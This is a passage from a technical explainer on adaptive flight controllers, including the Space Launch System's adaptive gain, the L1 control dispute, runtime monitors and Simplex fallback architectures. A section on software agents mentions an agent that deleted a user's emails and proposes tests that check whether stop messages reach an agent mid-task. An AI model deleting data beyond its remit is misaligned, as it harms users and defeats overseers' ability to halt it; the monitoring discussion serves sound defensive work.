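The correction requires knowing the limit and how strongly the actuator affects the plant. It also doesn't give the operator more control, because the output stays at 1 until the command comes down. In the X-15 simulation described earlier, the damaged tail surface had the effect of only 6 degrees of travel, and the controller worked at or near its limits for long periods. Learning can therefore continue under saturation, at least in simulation.

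### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, has a controller with an adaptive part that combines several of these ideas. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA's Space Launch* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier failures that the adaptive part might have prevented. In 1995, for instance, a Conestoga rocket was lost after its controller interacted with the bending of its structure, causing a limit cycle that used up the hydraulic fluid that moved the engine nozzles.

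The rocket's main controller uses a schedule of gains worked out before flight. The adaptive part multiplies the resulting command in each axis by a single number, *k*. Leaving out the limits and simplifying a filter, VanZwieten and colleagues write its rule as

(1/*c*) d*k*/d*t* = *K*ₑ*y*ₑ − *K*ₛ*y*ₛ − (*k* − 1)

Here *y*ₑ measures how far the rocket's response differs from a reference model's, *y*ₛ measures rapid activity in the steering commands, and *c* sets the speed. A sluggish response raises the gain *k*, and fast oscillation lowers it. If the error adds 0.4 and the oscillation subtracts 0.1, *k* settles at 1.3.

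The last term is leakage that pulls *k* towards 1 instead of zero. When there is nothing to correct, it returns the rocket to the gains its engineers chose and tested, so the bias that leakage usually introduces does little harm. The early design also limited *k* to between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to the margin engineers normally require for a fixed gain.

The oscillation term comes from the adaptive controllers of the early 1960s, including the X-15's MH-96. The MH-96 raised its gain until it produced a small oscillation, but the rocket's designers ruled out that approach. They also filtered constant signals out of the error measurement so that a large steady error can't hold the gain at its upper limit. A second filter removes fast changes in *k*, because the gain could otherwise oscillate after reaching one of its limits.

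### Tests on an F/A-18

In November and December 2013, NASA tested prototype flight software for the rocket on an F/A-18 fighter. Other software slowed the aircraft's pitch response to match the rocket's, and the rocket's controller then flew the aircraft for about 70 seconds at a time. VanZwieten and colleagues report more than 100 of these runs in one passage and 95 in another. Hanson, Miller and colleagues (2015) report about 100 in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*.

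The engineers flew the same faults with and without adaptation:

| Simulated fault | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, a less stable rocket and two engines stuck at full deflection | Rocket lost | Gain rises and the rocket recovers |
| Gain too high and unstable bending | Loads exceed the structural limit | Gain falls; recovery in simulation, but only a delayed loss in flight |

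The loss in the second case occurred only in the calculations, and the aircraft itself was not in danger. According to Hanson and colleagues, the ailerons that imitated the bending were more effective in flight than in simulation, so the instability was larger. The team also deliberately destabilized one of the F/A-18's own structural vibrations, and the adaptive controller suppressed it.

The most useful warning was that a pilot's own steering could lower the gain. In 25 runs, one of two pilots steered by hand, and some of their stick movements were fast enough for the controller to count them as unwanted oscillation and reduce the gain. The aircraft became sluggish, so the pilot moved the stick harder, and the gain fell further. In three of four fault-free comparisons, adaptation increased the pilot's workload. Steering more gently largely avoided the problem, but that is hard to do in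 an emergency. Stick movements had lowered the MH-96's gain in the same way half a century earlier.

The tests show that two controllers, each acceptable on its own, can form a new loop. They don't rule out an adaptive controller and a pilot working together, because the steering mode was a prototype and most runs went badly even without adaptation. When the fixed gain was too high, adaptation made oscillation less likely.

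### Verification and space flight

After the aircraft tests, engineers spent two years examining the controller. In detailed simulations, adaptation increased the gain the rocket could tolerate by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. They proved stability for a modified version of the error and leakage terms. VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no way to prove stability for the oscillation term, so they relied on describing functions, simulations and attempts to make it fail.

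The controller first flew to space on the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022 and stayed active until the main engines shut down. The gains mostly stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except for a larger change in yaw between about 110 and 130 seconds into the flight, as the boosters burned out unevenly. That change was within the predicted range. The roll gain was more active than predicted, probably because of friction in the engine mounts. Aerospace America's *Autonomous systems adapting to uncertain and contested operating conditions* also reports that the rocket and its adaptive controller performed normally.

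This is good evidence that adaptation did no harm on a healthy rocket, but much weaker evidence that it could save a failing one, because the flight never required it to. Artemis II launched with four astronauts on 1 April 2026. NASA's early assessment (2026) reported that the rocket met its objectives but didn't mention the adaptive controller.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Most of the changes above give up some speed or accuracy for robustness. But Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, claim that L1 adaptive control, named after a mathematical norm used in its proofs, offers "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". In the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, its developers say that it separates estimation from control, so the learner can adapt as fast as the designer likes and the loop still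 tolerates some delay.

The method puts a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, between the learner's estimate and the actuator. The simplest case shows what the filter does. Let the plant be d*y*/d*t* = *u* + θ, where θ is an unknown disturbance, and let the desired behaviour be d*y*/d*t* = −*ay*. The controller applies *u* = −*ay* + *v*, where *v* is minus the filtered estimate of θ. If the learner is infinitely fast, its estimate is always exact. With a filter that passes changes slower than about ω, the equations then reduce to

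*u* = −(*a* + ω)*y* − *a*ω∫*y* d*t*

This is an ordinary fixed controller that responds to the present error and the running total of past errors. Its tolerance of delay depends on *a* and ω, not on the speed of learning, so the developers' claim holds here. But the resulting controller no longer learns, and a designer could have built it without a learner.

Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, argue that the filter is harmful. For a simple plant whose full state is measurable, they found that adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller weakened the guarantees of both performance and robustness. They also object to the very high adaptation gains recommended for the method, which can reduce the tolerance of unmodelled dynamics and make the equations hard for a computer to solve. In the simple case, with γ = 100,000 and *a* = 2, the most basic method of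 stepping the estimator forward needs more than 50,000 steps a second to remain stable.

*What is L1 adaptive control* adds that published comparisons favouring the method are misleading because they don't show which feature caused the improvement. Filters were already used in adaptive control. The paper also proposes its own scheme, which makes the trade-off between fast response and robustness explicit.

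The developers at the University of Illinois publicly called the 2014 paper's theoretical claims "plainly wrong." They published a rebuttal of each claim and a reply to a similar paper by Ortega and Panteley. Supporters can also point to flight tests based on the Rohrs counterexample, in which the controller remained stable on a small unmanned aircraft.

Those flights show that the method can work, but not what the learning contributes. The critics' comparison is also inconclusive, because a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the real system performs worse. A fair test would compare an L1 controller with a well-tuned fixed controller of similar bandwidth, on the same aircraft and with the same faults. In the simple case, at least, the trade-off between speed and robustness remains with the filter, but engineers set it by choosing ω instead of γ.

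### Not learning in service

A designer can also stop the learning before the system goes into service. Fixed settings can't drift or burst, and engineers can test the same controller that will later run. But a frozen controller can't adjust when the plant changes in a way nobody planned for. A gain schedule covers the changes that engineers can predict. The Space Launch System uses a gain schedule and adds only a small adaptive correction, which its designers insisted on being able to switch off.

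Aviation regulators have started with frozen models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes those that continue learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

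Medical-device rules allow more change if the manufacturer describes it beforehand. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan can include automatic updates, so it works somewhat like projection, with the regulator approving the boundary.

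Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

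The clause fits a forecasting model that trains on shortages it helped to create, but it fits parameter drift less well because a setting can drift under a steady command without any biased output returning as an input. The article's general robustness requirement is more relevant to drift, but it doesn't prescribe a particular change to the learning rule, such as a dead zone or a leakage term.

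## Detecting a runaway loop while the system runs

A learning rule can keep a controller's settings bounded and still allow values that make the loop unstable, and a controller that has stopped learning can still enter a limit cycle. Operators therefore also need a monitor, a program or circuit that tracks the running system and raises an alarm. Which failures a monitor can detect, and how soon, depends on what it measures.

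### Time at the actuator's limits

The simplest monitor measures how much of the last few seconds the actuator has spent at its travel or speed limit. It needs no model of the plant and can respond within a cycle or two of an oscillation.

It is a poor guide to severity, however. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, analyse the first flight of an X-15, in June 1959. The aircraft pitched up and down just before landing, once every 1.9 seconds, while its tail surfaces could move at only 15 degrees per second. Their formula for the lag that a speed limit adds gives these values at that frequency:

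| Swing requested, either side of centre | Share of time at the speed limit | Added lag (a full cycle is 360°) |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | none | none |
| 9° | all | 38° |
| 12° | all | 53° |
| 15° | all | 62° |

The monitor's reading stays at 100 per cent from 9 degrees upwards, while the lag that destabilises the loop keeps growing. Comparing the requested speed with the available speed is more informative.

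An actuator can also reach its speed limit harmlessly. In 1997 flight tests, a pilot gave one simulated aircraft a better handling score with a limit of 20 degrees per second than with no limit, because the limit softened an abrupt response. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that a speed limit can trigger an oscillation, that an oscillation can drive the actuator to its limit, and that severe limiting can occur without oscillation. This monitor also misses parameter drift, which can continue for minutes while the actuator stays well inside its limits.

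### Energy where an oscillation would appear

A monitor can filter the signal to the frequencies at which the loop would oscillate and measure its strength there. This detects an oscillation while it is still small, but the monitor has to record the signal for long enough to distinguish nearby frequencies. Separating frequencies 1 cycle per second apart takes about one second, and separating those 0.1 cycles per second apart takes about ten.

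In the last flight of the X-15-3, the limit cycle repeated about every 1.5 seconds. A detector that needed three cycles to recognize it would have taken 4.6 of the 17 seconds before the aircraft broke up.

A quiet band doesn't prove that the loop is stable. A large signal can mask the oscillation, as happened with the MH-96's gain changer. NASA also describes another cause, which engineers found on the X-15 ground simulator. Slack in the control linkage absorbed small movements, so the loop was effectively open. There was no oscillation to measure, and the gain drifted above its critical value. When a larger movement took up the slack, the loop closed and the controls shook. The engineers dealt with this partly by making the gain fall faster once the shaking began.

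### The size and speed of learned settings

Watching the settings themselves can reveal drift long before the output does. In the Rohrs experiment with a constant disturbance of 3, the measured output seemed to improve until the loop became unstable, at a feedback strength of about 17. The simplified drift equation for that experiment gives the following history:

| Time (seconds) | Strength of the learned feedback | Its rate of change per second | Measured output |
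|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 108 | 8.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 794 | 17 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

An alarm set at half the dangerous strength would sound after 108 seconds, more than eleven minutes before the instability. An alarm on the rate of change would work much worse because the drift slows as the system nears instability. It would sound at the start, when the learner should be adjusting quickly, and then stop.

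The designer has to know which gains are dangerous, and these can change. The highest safe gain fell during the X-15-3's final dive, and a monitor that tracked only the gain would have missed that change.

A neural network may have millions of weights with no known safe range, so engineers instead watch summary quantities such as the largest value estimate, which has a firm limit. In the Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, any estimate above 100 was certainly wrong, but crossing that limit never led to permanent runaway.

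### Prediction against measurement

A monitor can run a model of a healthy system alongside the real one and track the difference between their outputs, called the residual. Airbus uses this method on the A380 to detect oscillatory failures, in which a faulty component makes a control surface oscillate, putting loads on the aircraft's structure. Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016) explain in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* that designers can make the structure lighter if the monitor detects these failures early and reliably.

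Goupil's detector for the A380 predicts each control surface's position from the command and subtracts the prediction from the measured position to get a residual. It then counts how often the residual alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold.

Els (2019), in *Detection of Oscillatory Actuator Failures in Passenger Airliners*, compared this counting method with four alternatives on a simulated A380. The detectors had three cycles to respond, which is 3 seconds for an oscillation at 1 cycle per second (1 Hz) and 0.3 seconds at 10 Hz. A method passed at a given frequency and size only if it caught all ten test failures in time. With a false oscillation added to the position sensor's signal, the results were:

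| Method | What it does with the residual | Result between 1 and 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation counting | Counts alternating threshold crossings | Unreliable above 7.5 Hz |
| Integrated absolute error | Adds up the area of each swing | Worked only in narrow frequency ranges, mostly for very large oscillations |
| Fourier transform | Measures the strength at each frequency | Reliable |
| Fourier transform with several windows | The same, with shorter samples for faster oscillations | Reliable, and caught the smallest oscillations |
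| Phase-locked loop | Tries to lock a reference oscillation onto the signal | Reliable from about 0.2° |

Els attributes the counter's poor performance at high frequencies mainly to the time its filters need to respond. His rule of thumb is that an oscillation must be about 3.3 times the threshold for the counter to detect it within three cycles. Counting is still one of the two methods that need the least computation, which matters in a flight computer.

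He set each threshold at the lowest level that gave no false alarms in 1,000 fault-free runs of 30 seconds. A comparable new run therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding a given threshold, which works out to one false alarm in roughly eight hours, about the length of a long flight. Half of the runs used commands meant to stress the aircraft, so ordinary flying should produce fewer false alarms, but the training runs alone can't show that the rate is low enough for an airline.

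A more accurate model would shrink the residual during normal operation and allow a lower threshold. Designers can use measurements to correct the model as it runs, as Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) do in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft*. Designers must limit this correction, because a model that adjusts too freely starts to reproduce the fault, and the residual disappears.

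This kind of monitor would also miss many runaway learners, because the real actuator and the model receive the same command. If the learner's command oscillates, both follow it and the residual stays small. The monitor can detect this only if its model covers the whole loop, including what a healthy controller would have commanded.

### Whether the output still follows the command

When a pilot moves the stick, a monitor can compare the changes in command with the aircraft's response. ROVER, the Real-time Oscillation Verifier, uses these changes to detect oscillations in which the pilot is part of the loop and each correction arrives too late, adding to the next swing.

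Johnson (2002), in *Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)*, reports flight tests of ROVER on a modified F-16 in October 2001. ROVER raised an alarm only when four conditions held together: a pitch rate above 12 degrees per second, an elevator command above 5 degrees, a phase difference between command and response above 65 degrees, and an oscillation period of about 0.8 to 6.3 seconds. Large commands and fast responses are both normal in a fighter, but the phase difference suggests that the aircraft is no longer following the pilot.

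The pilots' own ratings decided whether an oscillation had occurred:

| Runs | Oscillations detected | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, original thresholds | 96 of 105 (91%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |
| Smoother tracking runs, original thresholds | 38 of 45 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| The same smoother runs, retuned thresholds | 76% | 12% |

False alarms depended heavily on the pilot. One pilot had 6 false alarms in 15 clean runs, and another, who moved the stick more aggressively, had 11 in 13. Retuning mainly raised the required timing difference from 65 degrees to 105. Johnson chose and tested the new thresholds on the same runs, so they would probably do worse on new flights.

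Later work still compares command with response. *A Method for PIO Suppression* reports that ROVER successfully detected PIO in simulator trials with human pilots. In *Evaluation of the phase-aggression criterion for PIO detection in real-time*, Fasiello, Jump and Masarati (2021) had a test pilot try a related method as a cockpit warning in a helicopter simulator. *Convolutional Neural Network for Detection and Quantification of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* instead trains a network on simulator flights labelled with pilots' ratings. Such a network can apply the ratings consistently, but it also learns any mistakes in them.

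### The command-response test

A detector that compares command changes with the system's response has nothing to compare while the command is steady. In a command-response test, the operator or a program changes the command by a small known amount, waits for the normal response time, and checks whether the output moved in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right speed. Changing the command back gives a second check. This is the most direct test for loss of command response, because it covers the whole path from the command to the plant.

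Changing the command slightly and timing the response can reveal a fault that does not show once the output has settled. In the drift example, a controller with the estimate *b̂* = 1 and one whose estimate had drifted to 0.1 both held the output exactly on the command. If the command changes by 0.1, the healthy loop covers 63 per cent of the change in 0.5 time units, while the drifted one takes only 0.05. This test exposes the drift before *b̂* reaches zero and also gives the learner some of the information it was missing.

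A small change takes time to detect in noisy measurements. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the test should move the output by 0.5. The monitor averages *n* measurements before the change and *n* after it, and reports a failure if the difference is below 0.25. To keep the rates of false alarms and missed failures at 1 per cent each, *n* has to be about 173. At ten measurements a second, the monitor has to measure for about 17 seconds before the change and another 17 after the output has settled. Halving the test change makes both periods four times as long.

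The test's result also depends on the size of the change. The capped loop with a gain of 4 ignored small commands but responded to larger ones, so it would pass a test that used a large change even though the operator had lost fine control.

Checking only whether a unit moves in the commanded direction can miss a runaway loop, because a stuck unit can still move slightly that way. A command of −0.5 lowered the stuck recurrent unit only from 0.96 to 0.80. A responsive unit with a self-connection of 0.5 would have fallen to −0.69.

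The test doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A car at full throttle on a steep hill fails it even when the controller is working properly. A faulty system can also pass, because adaptation can compensate for the fault and keep the response normal. According to NASA, pilots of the X-15-3 generally did not notice failed electronic components, partly because the adaptive gain made up for them. The test also disturbs the plant, so nobody would want to run it at certain times, such as just before landing.

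### Repeated actions in software agents

For a language-model agent, the usual sign of a loop is repetition. A simple monitor stores each action with its result and raises an alarm after, say, five identical pairs in a row. An agent that alternates between making an edit and undoing it would not trigger this alarm, so the monitor should also compare the last two actions with the two before them, the last three with the previous three, and so on.

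Some repetition is legitimate. An agent that checks every ten seconds whether a twenty-minute job has finished performs the same action 120 times, usually with the same result. Pipis and colleagues define looping as 20 appearances of a 30-token sequence. A model correctly writing out 1/7 to enough decimal places would meet that definition, because the digits 142857 repeat forever. The definition can also detect loops late, because if the repeats don't overlap, the model has to write at least 600 tokens before it applies.

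Monitors can instead measure progress, such as by counting the software tests that still fail. This can catch a loop whose wording changes each time, which an exact comparison would miss. But checks for repetition or lack of progress might not have caught the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, because each deletion could involve a different email and the number of old emails was falling.

A command-response test fits that case better. During a long task, the software could send the agent a harmless instruction, such as to write a given word to a log before its next action, and then check the log for that word. If the word doesn't appear, a stop message might not work either. If it does, the operator knows that messages reach the model during the task, but the model might still give a stop instruction less weight than the task.

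### The trade between delay and false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold. Suppose one takes a reading each second, and in healthy running the readings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A runaway oscillation starts at a size of 0.1 and grows by a tenth every second, like the bare model at a gain of 2.1. A slow drift instead adds 0.01 a second. Ignoring the noise on top of the fault, the choice of threshold has these effects:

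| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay for the oscillation | Delay for the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 4.4 hours | 39 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| 5 | 20 days | 41 seconds | 8.3 minutes |
| 6 | 16 years | 43 seconds | 10 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 delays the alarm for the oscillation by only 7 seconds, because exponential growth soon passes any fixed level. The same change delays the alarm for the drift by five minutes. A high threshold therefore works well against an exponential runaway, provided the system can survive an error of that size. To detect slow drift, engineers need a different measurement, such as the size of the settings.

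Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold can improve the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay. With a threshold of 2 and three consecutive readings required, false alarms occur about every 3 hours and the oscillation triggers the alarm after about 34 seconds. That is 5 seconds sooner than with a single reading above 4, with only slightly more false alarms. The calculation assumes that healthy readings are independent, which would not hold during a three-second gust of wind. Real disturbances also produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve does.

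False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. In the ROVER tests, two thirds of the runs contained an oscillation. If only 1 run in 1,000 did, the retuned detector would raise about 120 false alarms per 1,000 runs. Only about 1 alarm in 160 would be real, so pilots would soon learn to ignore them.

To measure false alarms, engineers have to let the system keep running after an alarm. Johnson recorded ROVER's detections with its corrective action switched off. By contrast, the guard in Bu and colleagues' experiments ended each run as soon as it triggered, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

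### Monitors that fail together with the learner

A monitor that uses the learner's sensor also receives the sensor's errors. If the constant disturbance of 3 in the Rohrs experiment is a sensor offset, the plant's true output moves from −1.7 to −2.9 while the measured output falls towards the command of zero. A monitor on the same sensor therefore shows steady improvement. A second, independent sensor would show the error growing from the start.

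A monitor that shares a filter with the learner can detect an oscillation late. If the filter cuts oscillations at one frequency to a tenth of their size, a monitor with a threshold of 1 won't respond to an oscillation at that frequency until its true size reaches 10. A monitor that shares a processor with the learner may stop running when it is most needed, because an overloaded learner can use up the processor time the monitor requires.

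A monitor can lose most of its benefit if it shares even a few causes of failure with the learner it checks. Suppose a learner fails in 1 mission in 1,000 and an independent monitor misses 1 failure in 100. Undetected failures then occur in 1 mission in 100,000. If a tenth of the learner's failures come from a sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,000. Even if the monitor missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other failures, the rate would still be about 1 in 10,000.

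Comparing separate measurements removes some of these shared failures. Xue and Yao (2019) argue in *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System Using Voting and Comparing Monitors* that model-based monitors can't cover every source of oscillation in a flight control system. With three sensors, a voting circuit can take the middle reading and ignore one that oscillates. Voting doesn't help if three computers run the same learned controller on the same data, because all three make the same mistake.

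### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a separate counter that restarts a computer unless the program resets the counter in time. For example, a control program that runs every 10 milliseconds might reset a watchdog that expires after 50 milliseconds. If the program crashes or freezes, the resets stop and the watchdog restarts the computer within 50 milliseconds. The timer needs no model of the plant, and it works best with its own clock and power supply.

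A watchdog timer, which restarts the system if the program stops resetting it, can fail to detect a runaway loop. If the reset instruction is inside the loop, every pass resets the timer, even if the loop does no useful work. Some programmers put the reset in a routine that the hardware runs at regular intervals, and that routine can keep running after the main program is stuck. The timer also fails to detect a learning controller that is driving its settings towards instability, because the controller still computes its wrong answers on time.

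Better designs reset the watchdog only after the program has read a new measurement, read the current command and sent a new output. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a short loop. These checks confirm that the steps ran, but not that they had any useful effect.

The overloaded server described earlier keeps processing requests throughout the collapse, so a watchdog that accepts any processed request as a sign of health never acts. If the server must instead report answers that reached clients before the clients timed out, it stops resetting the watchdog's timer within seconds of the collapse.

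## Taking control back: stopping, fallback controllers and restart

An alarm helps only if something can still bring the plant back under control. Engineers therefore decide in advance what will take over from a learning controller and how far the plant can deviate before it is too late to take over.

### The Simplex pattern

Engineers often pair a controller that they cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can verify. In the Simplex architecture, the learning controller normally drives the actuator while a verified fallback controller computes its own output. A monitor checks the state of the plant, and a switch passes one of the two outputs to the actuator. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001 Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

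The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the fallback can keep the plant safe from then on. A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from one metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but no braking controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the plant is still in a recoverable state, before it breaks a limit.

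In each cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and works out which states the plant could be in by the time the fallback takes effect, assuming the worst command from the learner until then. If the fallback can recover the plant from all of those states, the learner keeps control. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the fallback.

### The last moment to switch

In the plant d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, the actuator can deliver any *u* between −1 and 1. With *u* = 0, *x* doubles every 0.69 seconds. The strongest downward correction, *u* = −1, gives d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 1, which is negative only while *x* is below 1. Once *x* exceeds 1, no controller can stop it from growing. Likewise, once *x* drops below −1, no controller can stop it from falling further.

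Suppose that switching takes τ seconds and that the learner applies *u* = 1 throughout. Then *x* + 1 grows as e^*t*, so *x* stays below 1 only if it starts below 2e^(−τ) − 1. A steady disturbance that adds 0.2 to d*x*/d*t* lowers this limit further:

| Switching time (seconds) | Switch must begin before *x* reaches | With the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
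| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | no safe value | no safe value |

A person who needs a second to notice a problem and press a button is too slow to protect this plant against the worst command. The X-15-3 depended on its pilot to disengage the adaptive system, and he apparently forgot.

A quicker rule, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes as common, shrinks the recoverable region by the plant's maximum speed multiplied by the time step. The maximum speed here is 2, so the monitor would switch at 0.8 for a 0.1-second delay and at 0.4 for a 0.3-second delay, slightly earlier than necessary.

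The fallback also needs a proof. Suppose it applies *u* = −2*x*, capped at the actuator's limits. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the cap has no effect and d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, so a textbook argument shows that *x* decays. If engineers certify only this region, the system must switch at 0.36 to allow for a delay of 0.1 seconds, although the fallback could recover from 0.81. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this gap as the main restriction that Simplex places on the high-performance controller. They narrow it by calculating the region for the current conditions while the system runs and by choosing among several fallbacks. In their tests for mobile robots, the arrangement stayed safe with deliberate faults and with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

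Another way to enlarge the certified region is to simulate the fallback continuously. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a state if a simulated backup manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends, within a fixed time, in a small region already known to be safe. In the example, if that region runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a 2-second simulation certifies states up to 0.93, and a 4-second simulation up to 0.99. The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the real plant were d*x*/d*t* = 1.2*x* + *u*, recovery would be impossible above 0.83, but the 2-second simulation would wrongly accept 0.9.

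Some designs don't require engineers to verify the fallback beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designers who put most of the verification effort into the fallback, monitor and switch with others who assume nothing about the fallback's safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace the advance proof. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This approach lets engineers use a more capable fallback, but the safety guarantee then depends on the checks and the model behind them.

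### Switching back

Returning control to the learner creates another loop. Suppose the fallback takes over when *x* reaches 0.8 and returns control at 0.1, and a faulty learner always pushes *x* upwards. The fallback needs about 2.5 seconds to bring *x* down to 0.1, and the learner pushes it back up to 0.8 in another half second. The system would repeat this three-second cycle indefinitely.

If both thresholds were 0.8, the two controllers would alternate as fast as the computer could switch, which engineers call chattering. Separating the thresholds slows the cycle, and limiting how many times the learner can regain control ends it. For instance, the switch could lock the learner out after its third failure until an engineer has examined it.

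### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out an architecture for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones, that contain software, including machine learning, not developed to the usual aviation standards. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active.

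The standard defines a trigger threshold inside an outer set of bounds. Crossing the threshold switches control to the fallback, and crossing the outer bounds counts as a failure of the protection. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery, and must prevent harmful jumps during the switch. They may use the system only where both a monitor and a fallback work. If the monitor is valid up to 10,000 metres and the fallback up to 8,000, they may use the learning controller only up to 8,000.

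According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance that the learner's task would demand. Certifying them still takes less work than certifying the learner, because they are simpler and stay the same when engineers update it.

A person can fill either role. The standard's first example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the unverified controller. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

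NASA applied the pattern to adaptive control on the F/A-18 that later tested the Space Launch System's controller. Hanson (2009), in *Capability Description for NASA's F/A-18 TN 853 as a Testbed*, describes three states:

| State | What the research computer does | Which computer flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Has no control | The standard F/A-18 flight computer |
| Armed | Starts computing its own copy of the standard control laws | The standard F/A-18 flight computer |
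| Engaged | Commands the control surfaces, using the experimental software if selected | The research computer |

The pilot had to arm the system and then engage it, and could disengage it at any time. Control also returned to the standard computer automatically after a system failure or when the aircraft crossed a fixed limit, such as a roll rate of 200 degrees per second. As in the example above, NASA assumed the worst case and restricted these flights to conditions where it predicted that even a command that threw the control surfaces to their limits would not overload the aircraft.

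NASA built the automatic limits to its safety-critical standard and made them impossible to change between flights. Most experimental software needed only the lower, mission-critical standard, so engineers could revise it quickly. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) describes an environment in which occasional failure was expected. Ten flights in 2011 revealed several ways a pilot and an adaptive controller could work against each other. In the later rocket tests, the adaptive controller reduced one of the F/A-18's own structural vibrations, but the controller's gain then oscillated and let the vibration return.

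Other NASA projects flew learning controllers. Williams-Hayes, Burken and colleagues describe an NF-15B whose neural network learned in flight in 2006 while engineers introduced aerodynamic failures. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a small remotely piloted aircraft whose pilot had no control in the fully autonomous mode but could intervene by returning to a safety mode that linked the stick directly to the control surfaces.

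Singletary and colleagues tested their method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, whose share rises from 0 to 1 near the edge of the safe region, so there is no sudden switch. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, it kept the jet within limits on altitude, position and load, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that the method works on a real jet against a human pilot's unsafe commands. The flights didn't test the faster commands that a learned controller could issue.

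AI agents have flown the same aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, a human safety pilot is aboard all such test flights. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme, which in April 2026 tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Lockheed Martin counts the intercepts but not the times anyone had to take control back, so the flights are better evidence of what the agents can do than of how well the safeguards work. By July 2026, tests had also begun on other F-16s modified to let AI agents fly them, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights,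 autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

### Ways to end a runaway state

A full handover to a fallback is one of several options, and each breaks different loops:

| Measure | What it ends | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning | Further change in the settings | The frozen settings are unstable |
| Restore earlier settings | Instability caused by what the learner has changed since | The plant has changed since engineers saved them |
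| Hand over to a fallback | Any loop that runs through the learner's output | The handover is too abrupt, or so gradual that it comes too late |
| Cut power to the actuators | Any loop that runs through the actuators | The plant needs control to stay safe |
| Restart the controller | Loops held in temporary memory | The plant can't wait for the restart |

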